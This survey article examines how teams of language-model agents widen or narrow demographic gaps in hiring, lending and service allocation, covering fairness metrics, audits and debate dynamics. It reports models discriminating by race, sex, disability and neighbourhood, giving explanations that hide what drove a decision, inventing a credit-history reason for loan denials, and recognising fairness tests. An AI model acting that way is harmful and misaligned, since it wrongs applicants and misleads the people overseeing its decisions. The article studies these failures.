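# Bias amplification among interacting language model agents in hiring, lending and resource allocation

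## Agent teams and how unequal outcomes are measured

Bias amplification among language model agents occurs when several AI programs exchange answers about a person and their joint decision treats demographic groups, such as men and women or different ethnic groups, more unequally than their separate decisions would have. Researchers study it mostly in tasks that resemble hiring, lending and the rationing of services such as medical care. Some teams widen the gap between groups and others narrow it. These results conflict partly because researchers use the same term for different measurements.

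A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. If the text pairs "nurse" with "she" far more often than with "he", a model that predicts well will reproduce the pairing, even though nobody programmed it to. It can learn to associate competence, risk or income with a name, an age or a sex in the same way. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) attributes the models' biases on race, age and gender to stereotypes and prejudices in the training data.

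Developers then train the model further, partly on human ratings of its answers, and this removes much of the open prejudice. It is harder to tell how much hidden prejudice remains. Li, Gao and Wang (2026) argue in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* that simple test questions conceal it. They write that most models, when asked whether a patient should get priority for an organ transplant, answer yes whoever the patient is. That answer doesn't show which of three patients the model would put first.

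### One application, three agents

An LLM agent is a language model with a task, a role and sometimes a memory or tools, whose output people treat as a decision or as input to one. The word has no settled meaning in industry; Fortune (2025) quoted LinkedIn's head of engineering, Mohak Shroff, saying an agent "is going to be many things". In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reserve "recruiting agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, observes through tools and adapts its next step as it goes. Most agents in the bias experiments are simpler and consist of a prompt containing a role, a file and a question.

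An agent team, called a multi-agent system in papers, is several such agents whose outputs feed into one another before a decision. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) sketches a small hiring team with a résumé screener, an HR assistant and a hiring manager. Suppose the team receives an application for a bookkeeping job. The screener reads the job description and the résumé and returns a verdict with a reason, perhaps that the candidate meets the requirements but has a fourteen-month gap in employment. The HR assistant, acting as specialist reviewer, receives the file with the screener's verdict and gives its own view. The manager agent then answers with both earlier responses in its prompt. In the sketch, the assistant responds again after seeing the manager's answer, and the manager then makes the final decision.

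Bias can enter through details such as the employment gap. If the screener gives the gap more weight in a woman's file than in a man's, the reviewer sees her résumé with the gap already emphasized. The reviewer might correct that emphasis, repeat it or add to it, and only an experiment can determine which.

The agents in a team can be copies of one model or different models. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a hiring team of four evaluators, assigned to subject matter, experience, impact and operational readiness. In the basic version, all four are copies of one model with different instructions. Each gives a score from 1 (strong no-hire) to 5 (strong hire) with a rationale, and the program sends all four answers to every evaluator for the next round. Madigan and colleagues put three different models in each team to get a wider range of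 opinions.

A team's communication structure, or topology, is the pattern of which agents read which others' answers. Chataigner and colleagues test five-agent versions of the usual structures. In a chain, each agent sees only the previous agent's answer, and the fifth decides. In a star, a central agent answers first, the four others respond, and the central agent decides after reading their responses. In a fully connected team, every agent answers alone, then revises twice after reading all the others' answers, and a majority vote determines the final answer. They also test a mesh, where each agent reads three of the other four, and a cycle, which is a chain whose last answer returns to the first agent. These structures differ in how much one biased agent can influence the others.

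In a debate, agents answer, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise. Madigan and colleagues use two forms of it. In Memory, agents see the discussion so far and suggest refinements. In Collective Refinement, each agent first drafts an answer independently, then revises it against the others' drafts. After every round, the program checks whether all three agents agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, which rarely happened, the last agent's answer stands. The prompt tells each agent to "consider the opinions of others in the discussion" and to mention them in its reasons, so some of the convergence in these debates follows from the instructions.

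### Where such teams are in use

LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, the best-documented deployment in hiring, has a star structure, in which all communication passes through a supervisor agent. LinkedIn's AI chief, Deepak Agarwal, said at a VentureBeat event that the supervisor takes the recruiter's requirements and directs narrower agents for intake and sourcing. According to HR Dive, the product also prescreens candidates by message and assesses applicants from their profiles, résumés and answers to screening questions.

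During the global rollout, Computer Weekly reported LinkedIn's claim that the tool saves recruiters four hours per role and cuts the number of profiles they review by 62%. Both figures concern recruiters' time, but the second also bears on fairness, because a recruiter who opens fewer profiles leaves more of the sorting to the agents. Adoption is uneven. The Indian IT company TCS, a pilot customer, told Business Today (2026) in September that it was only halfway through. According to the same article, the tool can assess only candidates whose data it can reach, which puts people with little digital footprint at a disadvantage before the agents compare any candidates.

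*Zara* (2025) describes a second live system, which interviews candidates on micro1's hiring platform and then writes structured evaluations of them. It runs mainly on GPT-4o, with other models in support, so it is hardly a team of agents that deliberate. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) reports a trial of a modular multi-agent assistant with 64 real applicants for one Python engineering post. The assistant needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter, and a human made the final decision.

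Surveys of "AI in recruitment" are a poor guide to agent teams and their outcomes. A Deloitte India survey of campus hiring found that résumé screening was the leading use of AI, at 72%, as IANS reported in *86 pc Indian organisations say AI or Agentic AI transforming recruitment processes* (2026). That figure does not separate agent teams from other kinds of AI.

There is less first-hand evidence for credit. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Of the 69 systems with a stated field, 44% were in finance and banking, though builders could choose more than one field. That category covers far more than lending decisions, and the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats another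 source's claim that a mortgage lender approved loans twenty times faster with agents handling the paperwork, but does not identify who or what made the decisions. The other credit teams are research prototypes. *CreditXAI* (2025) rates companies, and *MASCA* (2025) assesses credit. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested five models on small-business loans, with each model working alone to assist human underwriters.

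None of these sources documents an agent team deciding who receives a public service. In the closest case from Pan and colleagues' interviews, the agents are on the applicant's side, helping clinicians prepare and obtain insurance approval for their patients.

Nearly all deployed systems keep people in the loop. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the deployed systems run at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and over 90% serve human users directly. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on recruitment AI and found none establishing that a system can safely make the final employment decision itself. But requiring human approval protects candidates less than it seems to. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) observe in *Can AI Judge You?* that a screening system can influence which applications get attention, and how candidates are characterized, before any recruiter looks at them. Deployed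 systems also look more like chains and stars, with a person at the end, than like the multi-round debates common in the experimental literature.

### Measuring a group gap

If 100 men and 100 women apply for the same kind of job and a single agent shortlists 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection-rate gap is 10 percentage points (50% minus 40%). A gap of zero is called demographic parity. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.8, which is the threshold in the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb for adverse impact. If a team of agents then shortlists 50 men and 35 women from the same applicants, the gap grows to 15 points and the ratio falls to 0.7. This is amplification in its simplest sense, meaning that the gap between groups is larger in the team's final decision than in its members' decisions when they work alone.

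Selection rates take no account of who deserved to be on the list. Equalized odds does. It asks for two things to be the same in both groups: the share of qualified people whom the system accepts (the true positive rate) and the share of unqualified people whom it accepts (the false positive rate). Madigan and colleagues add the two differences:

ΔEO = |TPR(men) − TPR(women)| + |FPR(men) − FPR(women)|

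Other authors use only the larger of the two, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups in the share of decisions that are correct.

For example, suppose half of each group is qualified. The single agent and the team each shortlist 40 of the 50 qualified men and 10 of the 50 unqualified men, and they differ only in how they treat women.

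| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Women shortlisted, of 100 | 40 | 35 |
| of whom qualified | 32 | 30 |
| of whom unqualified | 8 | 5 |
| Selection-rate gap | 10 points | 15 points |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Equalized-odds difference | 20 points | 30 points |
| Accuracy gap | 6 points | 5 points |

The team has a smaller accuracy gap than the single agent, so it is slightly fairer by that measure, but it is less fair by selection rates and equalized odds. It rejects two more qualified women than the single agent did, but also three more unqualified women, so it makes one fewer error about women overall. The accuracy gap counts wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances equally, although the first harm applicants and the second favour them. A system could therefore have an accuracy gap of zero even if it made only wrongful acceptances among men and only wrongful rejections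 among women.

Equalized odds and accuracy both need a record of the right answer. Loan files may contain one, since the bank knows who defaulted, but hiring files seldom do, because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed. Real men and women in a dataset also differ in more than sex, so a gap in outcomes reflects both how the model treats each group and how their files differ.

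A name or label swap avoids both problems. The tester changes only the demographic signal in a file and compares the decisions. Ganesh and colleagues took 200 pairs of a job description and a résumé and made 40 variants of each, representing different genders and ethnicities, for 8,000 résumés in all. Since the variants of a pair carry the same qualifications, a systematic difference in scores must come from the signal. The swap takes some care because other details in the file may also indicate gender or ethnicity. One profile in Madigan and colleagues' income data describes a man whose relationship to the head of the household is "Husband", so changing only "Male" to "Female" would make the file contradict itself.

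LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can accept a candidate in one run and reject the identical file in another. The amount of this variation is the noise floor. Chataigner and colleagues estimated it by running each team five times without any intervention and comparing all ten pairs of runs. The runs hardly differed for some models but varied substantially for others, including one with its extended reasoning switched on. Decisions can also depend on how files are presented. Roy and colleagues found that when a model compares two résumés, their order significantly affects which one it picks.

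Sample size also adds uncertainty. If the 200 applicants above were a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of the single agent's 10-point gap would be about 7 points, so that gap alone would be weak evidence of a general tendency.

### Three meanings of "amplification"

Madigan and colleagues use "amplification" to mean an increase in the gap between groups. They subtract a member's gap from the team's gap and divide the result by the member's gap. In the example above, this gives (15 − 10) / 10, an increase of one half. Because the change is measured relative to the starting gap, a move from 1 point to 3 counts as more amplification than a move from 10 to 15. The result also depends on which member is used as the baseline. If a team's members have gaps of 4, 10 and 16 points and its final decision has a gap of 12, the team is worse than two of its members and the members' average,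 but better than the third member.

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) measure bias amplification by counting agents with stereotyped answers. Their agents answer questions about a social situation with three options. Two express a stereotype about some group, and the third, "unknown", is correct. The amplification rate at a given round is the number of agents with a stereotyped answer at that round divided by the number at the start. If one of four agents starts with a stereotyped answer and three have one at the end, the final rate is 3. This tracks the spread of stereotypes through a team reasonably well, but nobody in the task is hired or refused. Both stereotyped options also count as biased even when they stereotype different groups, so the rate can be high without any one group being consistently disadvantaged.

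Li and colleagues treat an agent's certainty as a measure of its bias. Each agent sees three people of different age, gender and race and divides a probability of 1 among them. The researchers count any departure from an even split as bias and measure it with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With three options, their formula reduces to the largest probability minus the smallest. An agent that gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.4. If the next agent gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it scores 0.6, which is 1.5 times as high. The paper's worked example gives 0.267 and 0.400 for these two answers, which do not match its formula, but the ratio is the same. Amplification here means that the average score rises from one agent to the next.

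Certainty can rise while the gap between groups stays at zero. Suppose a team fills two posts, and one man and one woman compete for each. The opening agent gives the man a 0.6 chance and the woman 0.4 for the first post, and the reverse for the second. After discussion, the man has 0.9 and the woman 0.1 for the first post, and the reverse for the second. The Gini coefficient has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 for both posts, a fourfold amplification by Li and colleagues' definition, but the average chance is still 0.5 for both men and women. If the team had instead started with the 0.9 and 0.1 figures and ended by giving the man 0.6 for both posts, certainty would have fallen while a gap of 20 points opened between men and women.

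Ganesh and colleagues use "polarization" to mean that the agents' average score moves closer to one end of the scale. If every applicant's average rises from 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5, whatever the name on the résumé, the team has polarized, but the differences between groups have not changed. Polarization is therefore evidence about discrimination only if results are also compared by group. Li and colleagues made this comparison and found that their teams favoured younger people, women and Black people.

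## Documented bias in hiring, credit and allocation decisions by single models

Individual models may already treat demographic groups differently before interaction in a team widens or narrows the gap. Researchers have measured such gaps in single models many times in hiring, less often in lending and seldom in the allocation of scarce services. Some audits find that models rate Black or female applicants lower, while others find that models prefer them, and in a few cases the conflicting findings concern the same model.

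Every audit described below is a simulation in which researchers wrote the prompts, submitted the files and recorded the answers. Several used real job postings, résumés or mortgage records, but none observed a commercial product making actual decisions about applicants.

### Hiring

Most hiring audits copy the correspondence experiment, in which economists send employers matched applications under different names and count the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, with more than 83,000 applications, which found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. An audit of a language model gives the applications to the model in a prompt instead of sending them to an employer.

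In an early study, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) treated resume screening as a search. They used three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank them by similarity. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that White-associated names were favored in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%, with no difference in the rest. These percentages count narrow and wide advantages equally, and they don't show how many candidates would have lost a place. The result is also a poor guide to agents that give verdicts and reasons, because embedding models give neither.

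In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew work history, education and skills at random from real distributions and gave each résumé a name suggesting a Black or White man or woman. Compared with résumés with White men's names, those with Black women's names scored 0.379 points higher, White women's 0.223 points higher and Black men's 0.303 points lower.

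Those small differences can matter to candidates near a cutoff. The model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average shift of 0.3 points could come from moving 6% of candidates by one five-point step. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of the sample, Black women's chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher than that of comparable White men, White women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. Comparing all Black candidates with all White ones would have nearly hidden the penalty for Black men, because the overall difference was only 0.074 points. After adding four more models, the researchers reported in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) that all five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower.

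*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) makes the widest comparison across model generations. The study used 6,006 real entry-level postings, each with four pairs of candidates who were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. Fourteen models decided whether to give each candidate a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, about the same as the gap in human decisions.

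None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women most, by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure.

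A name can affect decisions about individual candidates even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two members of 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but it favored each group almost equally often, so the gap was 0.16 points. Some of these differences may be noise, since models can give different answers on identical files even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

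Knowledge at Wharton reports a similar pattern in an audit of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points, and still did so when the researchers changed the prompt or removed the interview transcripts.

Newer models show even less bias in a short test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). The applications covered hiring, lending and medical triage. Each model rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2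 percentage points, and the average rate was 56%.

This study is good evidence against large name effects in these five models under these prompts, but it does not rule out small ones. Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point rating, just short of the corrected significance threshold, and the study used only 12 base profiles per domain. Gao and colleagues found that one of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by 1.04 points, and a gap of that size in one model could easily disappear in an average over five.

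Effects are clearer when a résumé states the candidate's group outright. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had each of 29 models choose between two candidates 70,800 times across 177 occupations. A block near the top of each résumé gave the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Among the 20 models trained to follow instructions, being female raised the odds of selection by 13% and being Black by 8%, while reporting a disability lowered them by 6%. A 13% increase in odds means that a woman would be chosen over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100.

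### When a warning against bias stops working

Telling a hiring model to ignore race and sex can keep such gaps small in a simple test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that gaps in the open models they tested stayed below 2 percentage points when a short prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

The researchers then kept the warnings and added material that a real employer's prompt might contain, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap went from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to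 accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap that the added context produced favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and the largest reached 12 points. The careers page in one test, Meta's, praised diversity, but the gaps stayed about as large when the researchers deleted those phrases.

The models' explanations revealed none of this bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In a team whose members read one another's reasons, a reviewer who received one of these explanations would find nothing in it that pointed to discrimination.

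A different remedy was more reliable. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's internal activity on files signalling different groups and found the direction in which the activity differed. They then moved the activity to the midpoint along that direction while the model read a résumé. This kept gaps between groups below 2.5 points in every open model and setting tested. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a closed model does not have.

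### Pay estimates

A model that favours women for interviews can still assign them lower pay. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymized résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior personnel expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

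However, the versions also differed in how they described the candidate, with terms such as "understanding" and "people manager" in the female versions and "technical" and "technical lead" in the male ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Male names, titles and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, and where their effect was detectable, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the whole gap. Much of the main result therefore reflects how candidates are described, which a screening agent's summary could also affect.

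### Credit

Lending audits start from a large racial gap in human decisions. In 2023, American lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Hidden in the Reasons* and note that racial disparities remain after controlling for credit score, income and loan terms.

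In two earlier experiments, researchers told the model the applicant's race. Bowen and co-authors built 6,000 mortgage applications from 1,000 real records, varied race and credit score, and submitted them to GPT-4 Turbo, whose underwriting decisions showed racial disparities. Cook and Kazinnik changed only the stated race of simulated applicants and found racial gaps larger than those in historical lending. Agarwal and colleagues object that lending discrimination more often works through a proxy for race, such as neighbourhood, and that neither experiment could detect this.

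Their own audit uses 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from census tracts (small statistical areas) with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They submitted each application twice, keeping everything about the applicant the same. One version gave the tract's actual minority share and relative income, and the other gave the figures for a mostly White tract with a closely matched relative income in the same metropolitan area.

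Llama 3.1 8B denied applications from minority tracts 12.0 percentage points more often, on average, than the same applications placed in White tracts. The gap reached 20.6 points for Hispanic tracts in New York, where the model denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the White-tract versions. A version of Llama tuned for finance still had an average gap of 8.8 points. The gap was 4.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 points for Mistral 7B.

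The researchers then added instructions to be fair. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, for the three models that started with a substantial gap.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told it is a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama tuned for finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

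A more general instruction to be unbiased and obey the law widened Qwen's gap further, to 6.8 points. An instruction that halves the gap in one model can leave it unchanged or widen it in another.

The reasons for denial also differed, even when a model denied both versions. Mistral, whose decisions looked almost neutral, gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions from Hispanic areas of New York and 7.7% of the matched White-tract versions. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority tracts, although the prompt contained no credit history. In a team of agents, the next agent could treat that invented credit problem as a fact about the applicant.

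These gaps may overstate what a lender would see. The public records lack credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use, and the prompt stated the tract's minority share as a number. The models are also small, and most had not been trained on the prompt format used. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used much larger models and signalled race only through names, found no detectable gap in loan approvals. Because the two audits differ in both the model and the signal, it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

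### Allocation of scarce services

The best-known test outside hiring and credit is Discrim-Eval, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. Each of its 70 scenarios requires a yes-or-no decision about one person, on a matter such as an organ transplant or a visa, and the tester varies the person's age, sex and race. The transplant question, for which most models now output "yes" for everybody, comes from this test.

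Current models show little average gender bias on Discrim-Eval. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten frontier models. Their version of Discrim-Eval gave an average gender bias of 0.04, while a forced choice between two equal job candidates gave 0.39 on the same scale. The Discrim-Eval average was low partly because large differences on individual questions went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

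Discrim-Eval also leaves out scarcity, because each question concerns only one person. A study by Lukk (2026), which Vohra and Ravikiran describe and partly repeat, comes closer to a real allocation problem. Models judged appeals for charitable aid, either rating them one at a time or ranking them side by side. Black claimants had an advantage of 0.090 points in ratings but none in rankings, where Asian claimants lost 0.067 of a place. Switching from rating to ranking appeared to reverse the direction of bias toward minorities.

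Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. In hiring they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but their measurements in the other two domains were too imprecise to do so. With Lukk's original appeals, their five models produced two differences in the same directions as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The effect may therefore be specific to those appeals. In triage, changing the name did not detectably affect whether a model escalated a case. None of these 2026 audits covers housing or public benefits, so much less evidence supports claims about how models ration such services than claims about hiring.

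### Why the audits disagree about direction

Gao and colleagues offer the simplest explanation, which is that models have changed. In their results, an older model reproduced human discrimination, while newer ones reversed it or no longer showed it. But they tested only one older model, and other researchers have obtained different results with GPT-3.5. The table compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini across four audits, including *Fragile preferences*, which studies how the order of options affects a model's choices.

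| Model | Task | Result by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 (An and colleagues) | Women 0.45 points higher |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes or no to a phone screen (Gao and colleagues) | Men 1.92 percentage points higher |
| GPT-3.5 | Salary estimate (Keita and colleagues) | Men higher |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no to a phone screen (Gao and colleagues) | Women 1.85 percentage points higher |
| GPT-4o-mini | Choice between two candidates (*Fragile preferences*) | Women chosen 54.8% of the time |
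| GPT-4o-mini | Salary estimate as a recruiter (Keita and colleagues) | Men $899 higher |

Other audits of GPT-3.5 also report conflicting results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither. Both tested the same dated version, so differences between model generations cannot explain the disagreement.

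Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates in Gao and colleagues' audit, so the gap they found concerns who was among the 9% rejected, whereas An and colleagues' 80-point cutoff concerns who reached the top third. A model could plausibly favour men at one end of the range and women at the other. A salary estimate can also be read as a forecast. Men earn more on average, and a model that learned this from its training data would give a man the higher figure even while recommending the woman for interview. This is conjecture, but it would explain the split in GPT-4o-mini's results.

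Guey and colleagues found a similar split across the ten frontier models they tested. The models mostly favoured women when forced to choose between equal candidates, but their free-form writing still followed occupational stereotypes. An agent asked for both a verdict and a written assessment might therefore favour a woman in the verdict and stereotype her in the assessment.

Alignment training, in which developers later fit a model to human preferences and norms, may explain why models favour women and Black candidates in so many recent audits. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing ten pairs of models, each with one model from before that training and one from after. The advantages of female and Black candidates each grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disability grew two and a half times.

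Before alignment training, however, the models barely responded to anything in the résumés, including qualifications. Training also raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%, so much of the fivefold increase may come from the models learning to read résumés and do the task. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the weight on being female grew by roughly 10% to 50%, and the weight on disability shrank. This still supports a role for alignment training, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

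The published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, offers some further support for this explanation. In the safety portion, material advocating a group's equal standing covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race, and disabled candidates were also the group that gained no advantage. However, data from one model family can't establish the cause.

Realistic prompts mainly affect the size of the bias. The company details that Karvonen and Marks added turned small gaps into large ones without ever changing their direction. Adding length or detail to a prompt is not enough by itself to widen the gaps. An and colleagues' results held when they added full job postings, with and without an equal-opportunity statement.

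However, the wording of a job posting can change which candidates are disadvantaged. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models with differently worded postings. Assertive, "agentic" wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and communal wording partly undid the penalty. Coded hints of exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the effect was 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates. An employer's own advertisement may therefore be enough to reverse the recent lean towards women and minorities.

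### What a name test can and cannot show

A name suggests education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that the social class models inferred from a name closely followed the race they inferred. Class can also have a strong effect of its own. In Guey and colleagues' forced-choice test, models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. If a Black-associated name also suggests a working-class background, some of the apparent preference for Black candidates could be a preference for working-class candidates.

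Names are unlikely to explain all of the preference for Black candidates, because the models that Wang and colleagues tested still showed it when given a stated race and no name. However, stating race makes the purpose of a test easy to guess, and a model may behave more generously when the prompt looks like a test of fairness.

Vohra and Ravikiran examined how often models recognize bias tests. When four candidates in a ranking were identical apart from their names, the models always tied them, and when asked afterwards, they described the task as a bias or fairness test 89% of the time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie gives no information about whether a model is concealing a racial preference. When the researchers mixed the names among profiles of varying quality, the models volunteered that description in only 2% of cases.

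Karvonen and Marks found that the lean towards Black and female candidates grew as prompts became more realistic. More realistic prompts should have weakened the lean if recognition were its main source, so the finding counts against that explanation, at least for the models they used.

According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared different cues used to signal the same groups over 14.8 million prompts. The cues' effects on the models' answers overlapped only partly, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A model may also fail to recognize the intended group. In a check by Keita and colleagues, four models identified the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White versions only 8% of the time, usually answering that they could not tell. A measured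 gap between Black and White applicants may therefore be a gap between people whose race is marked and people whose race is not.

When a model compares candidates directly, the order in which they are listed can outweigh their other characteristics. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time when a man and a woman competed. If the tester had listed women in that position more often, the audit would have reported a large gender gap caused by order rather than gender. Vohra and Ravikiran balanced the order and still found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places among four candidates, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured in the same rankings.

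So many factors affect an audit's result that employers can't yet use audits to identify the least biased model. Guey and colleagues ranked nine models with eight different tests and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They found agreement of 0.07, no better than chance. Anyone assembling a team of models would therefore have to test each one on the team's task, with the same prompts and the same kind of answer, before attributing any gap in the final decision to interaction among them.

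## How a skew grows as agents read one another's answers

A team of agents can turn a slight preference into a firm one without learning anything new about the candidates. One agent slightly favours one candidate and writes down a reason. The next agent reads the same file along with that reason and treats it as further evidence, although everything in it came from the file.

Li and colleagues describe an example in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*. A website has to decide about three users, aged 50, 80 and 100, who are all accused of the same borderline violation. Four copies of DeepSeek-R1, working in a chain, each divided a probability of 1 among the three according to who should have priority. The first copy gave 0.5 to the 100-year-old, Isabel Rivera, and cited her age and Hispanic background. The second gave her 0.6 and repeated both points in nearly the same words. The third raised her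 share to 0.7 and the fourth kept it there, although none of the copies had found a new fact about her.

Repeating a reason can raise agents' confidence without adding evidence. Suppose an agent, judging from the file alone, prefers the first of two candidates with probability 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2. A second agent forms the same view from the same file. If it then counts the first agent's reason as independent evidence of equal strength, it multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69. A third agent that counts both earlier reasons gets 27 to 8, or 0.77. The probability should have stayed at 0.6, because all three opinions come from one file and, if the agents are copies, from one model.

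### What makes an agent give way

An experiment that measures deference has to separate the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of reconsidering. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small open models and 2,400 questions on knowledge, values and safety. Three copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers over several rounds. In the debate condition, each copy read the others' answers before revising, while in the control condition it had the same number of turns but saw only its own previous answer.

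The researchers also measured the influence of a peer's answer and reasons separately. When a Qwen3.5-9B agent read only the final answer of a peer who disagreed, the odds that it would prefer that answer to its own rose by a factor of about 1.8. When it read the peer's reasons with the final answer deleted, the odds rose by a factor of about 3.7. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, reasons accounted for 69% of the combined influence. On values questions, the share was between 66% and 70% in all three models.

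Agents had often made their decision before they wrote any reasons of their own. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the round's message. Among the Qwen agents that later changed their answer in debate, 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 22% in the control condition. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, at 52% against 35%. A reviewer agent's written justification may therefore be a poor record of why it agreed with the screener.

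Agreement reached this way adds little evidence that the answer is correct. The researchers measured this as the effective number of independent voters, 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents' correctness on the same question. Three agents whose errors are unrelated count as three voters, and three that always succeed or fail together count as one. On questions that had initially divided the team, the agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of separate reflection.

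Debate also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control, and was at best about one point more accurate than a simple vote on the first answers. When a two-to-one split ended in unanimity, the agents settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The study does not measure gaps between groups, but its results suggest that two agents with the same stereotype would usually win over a third without it.

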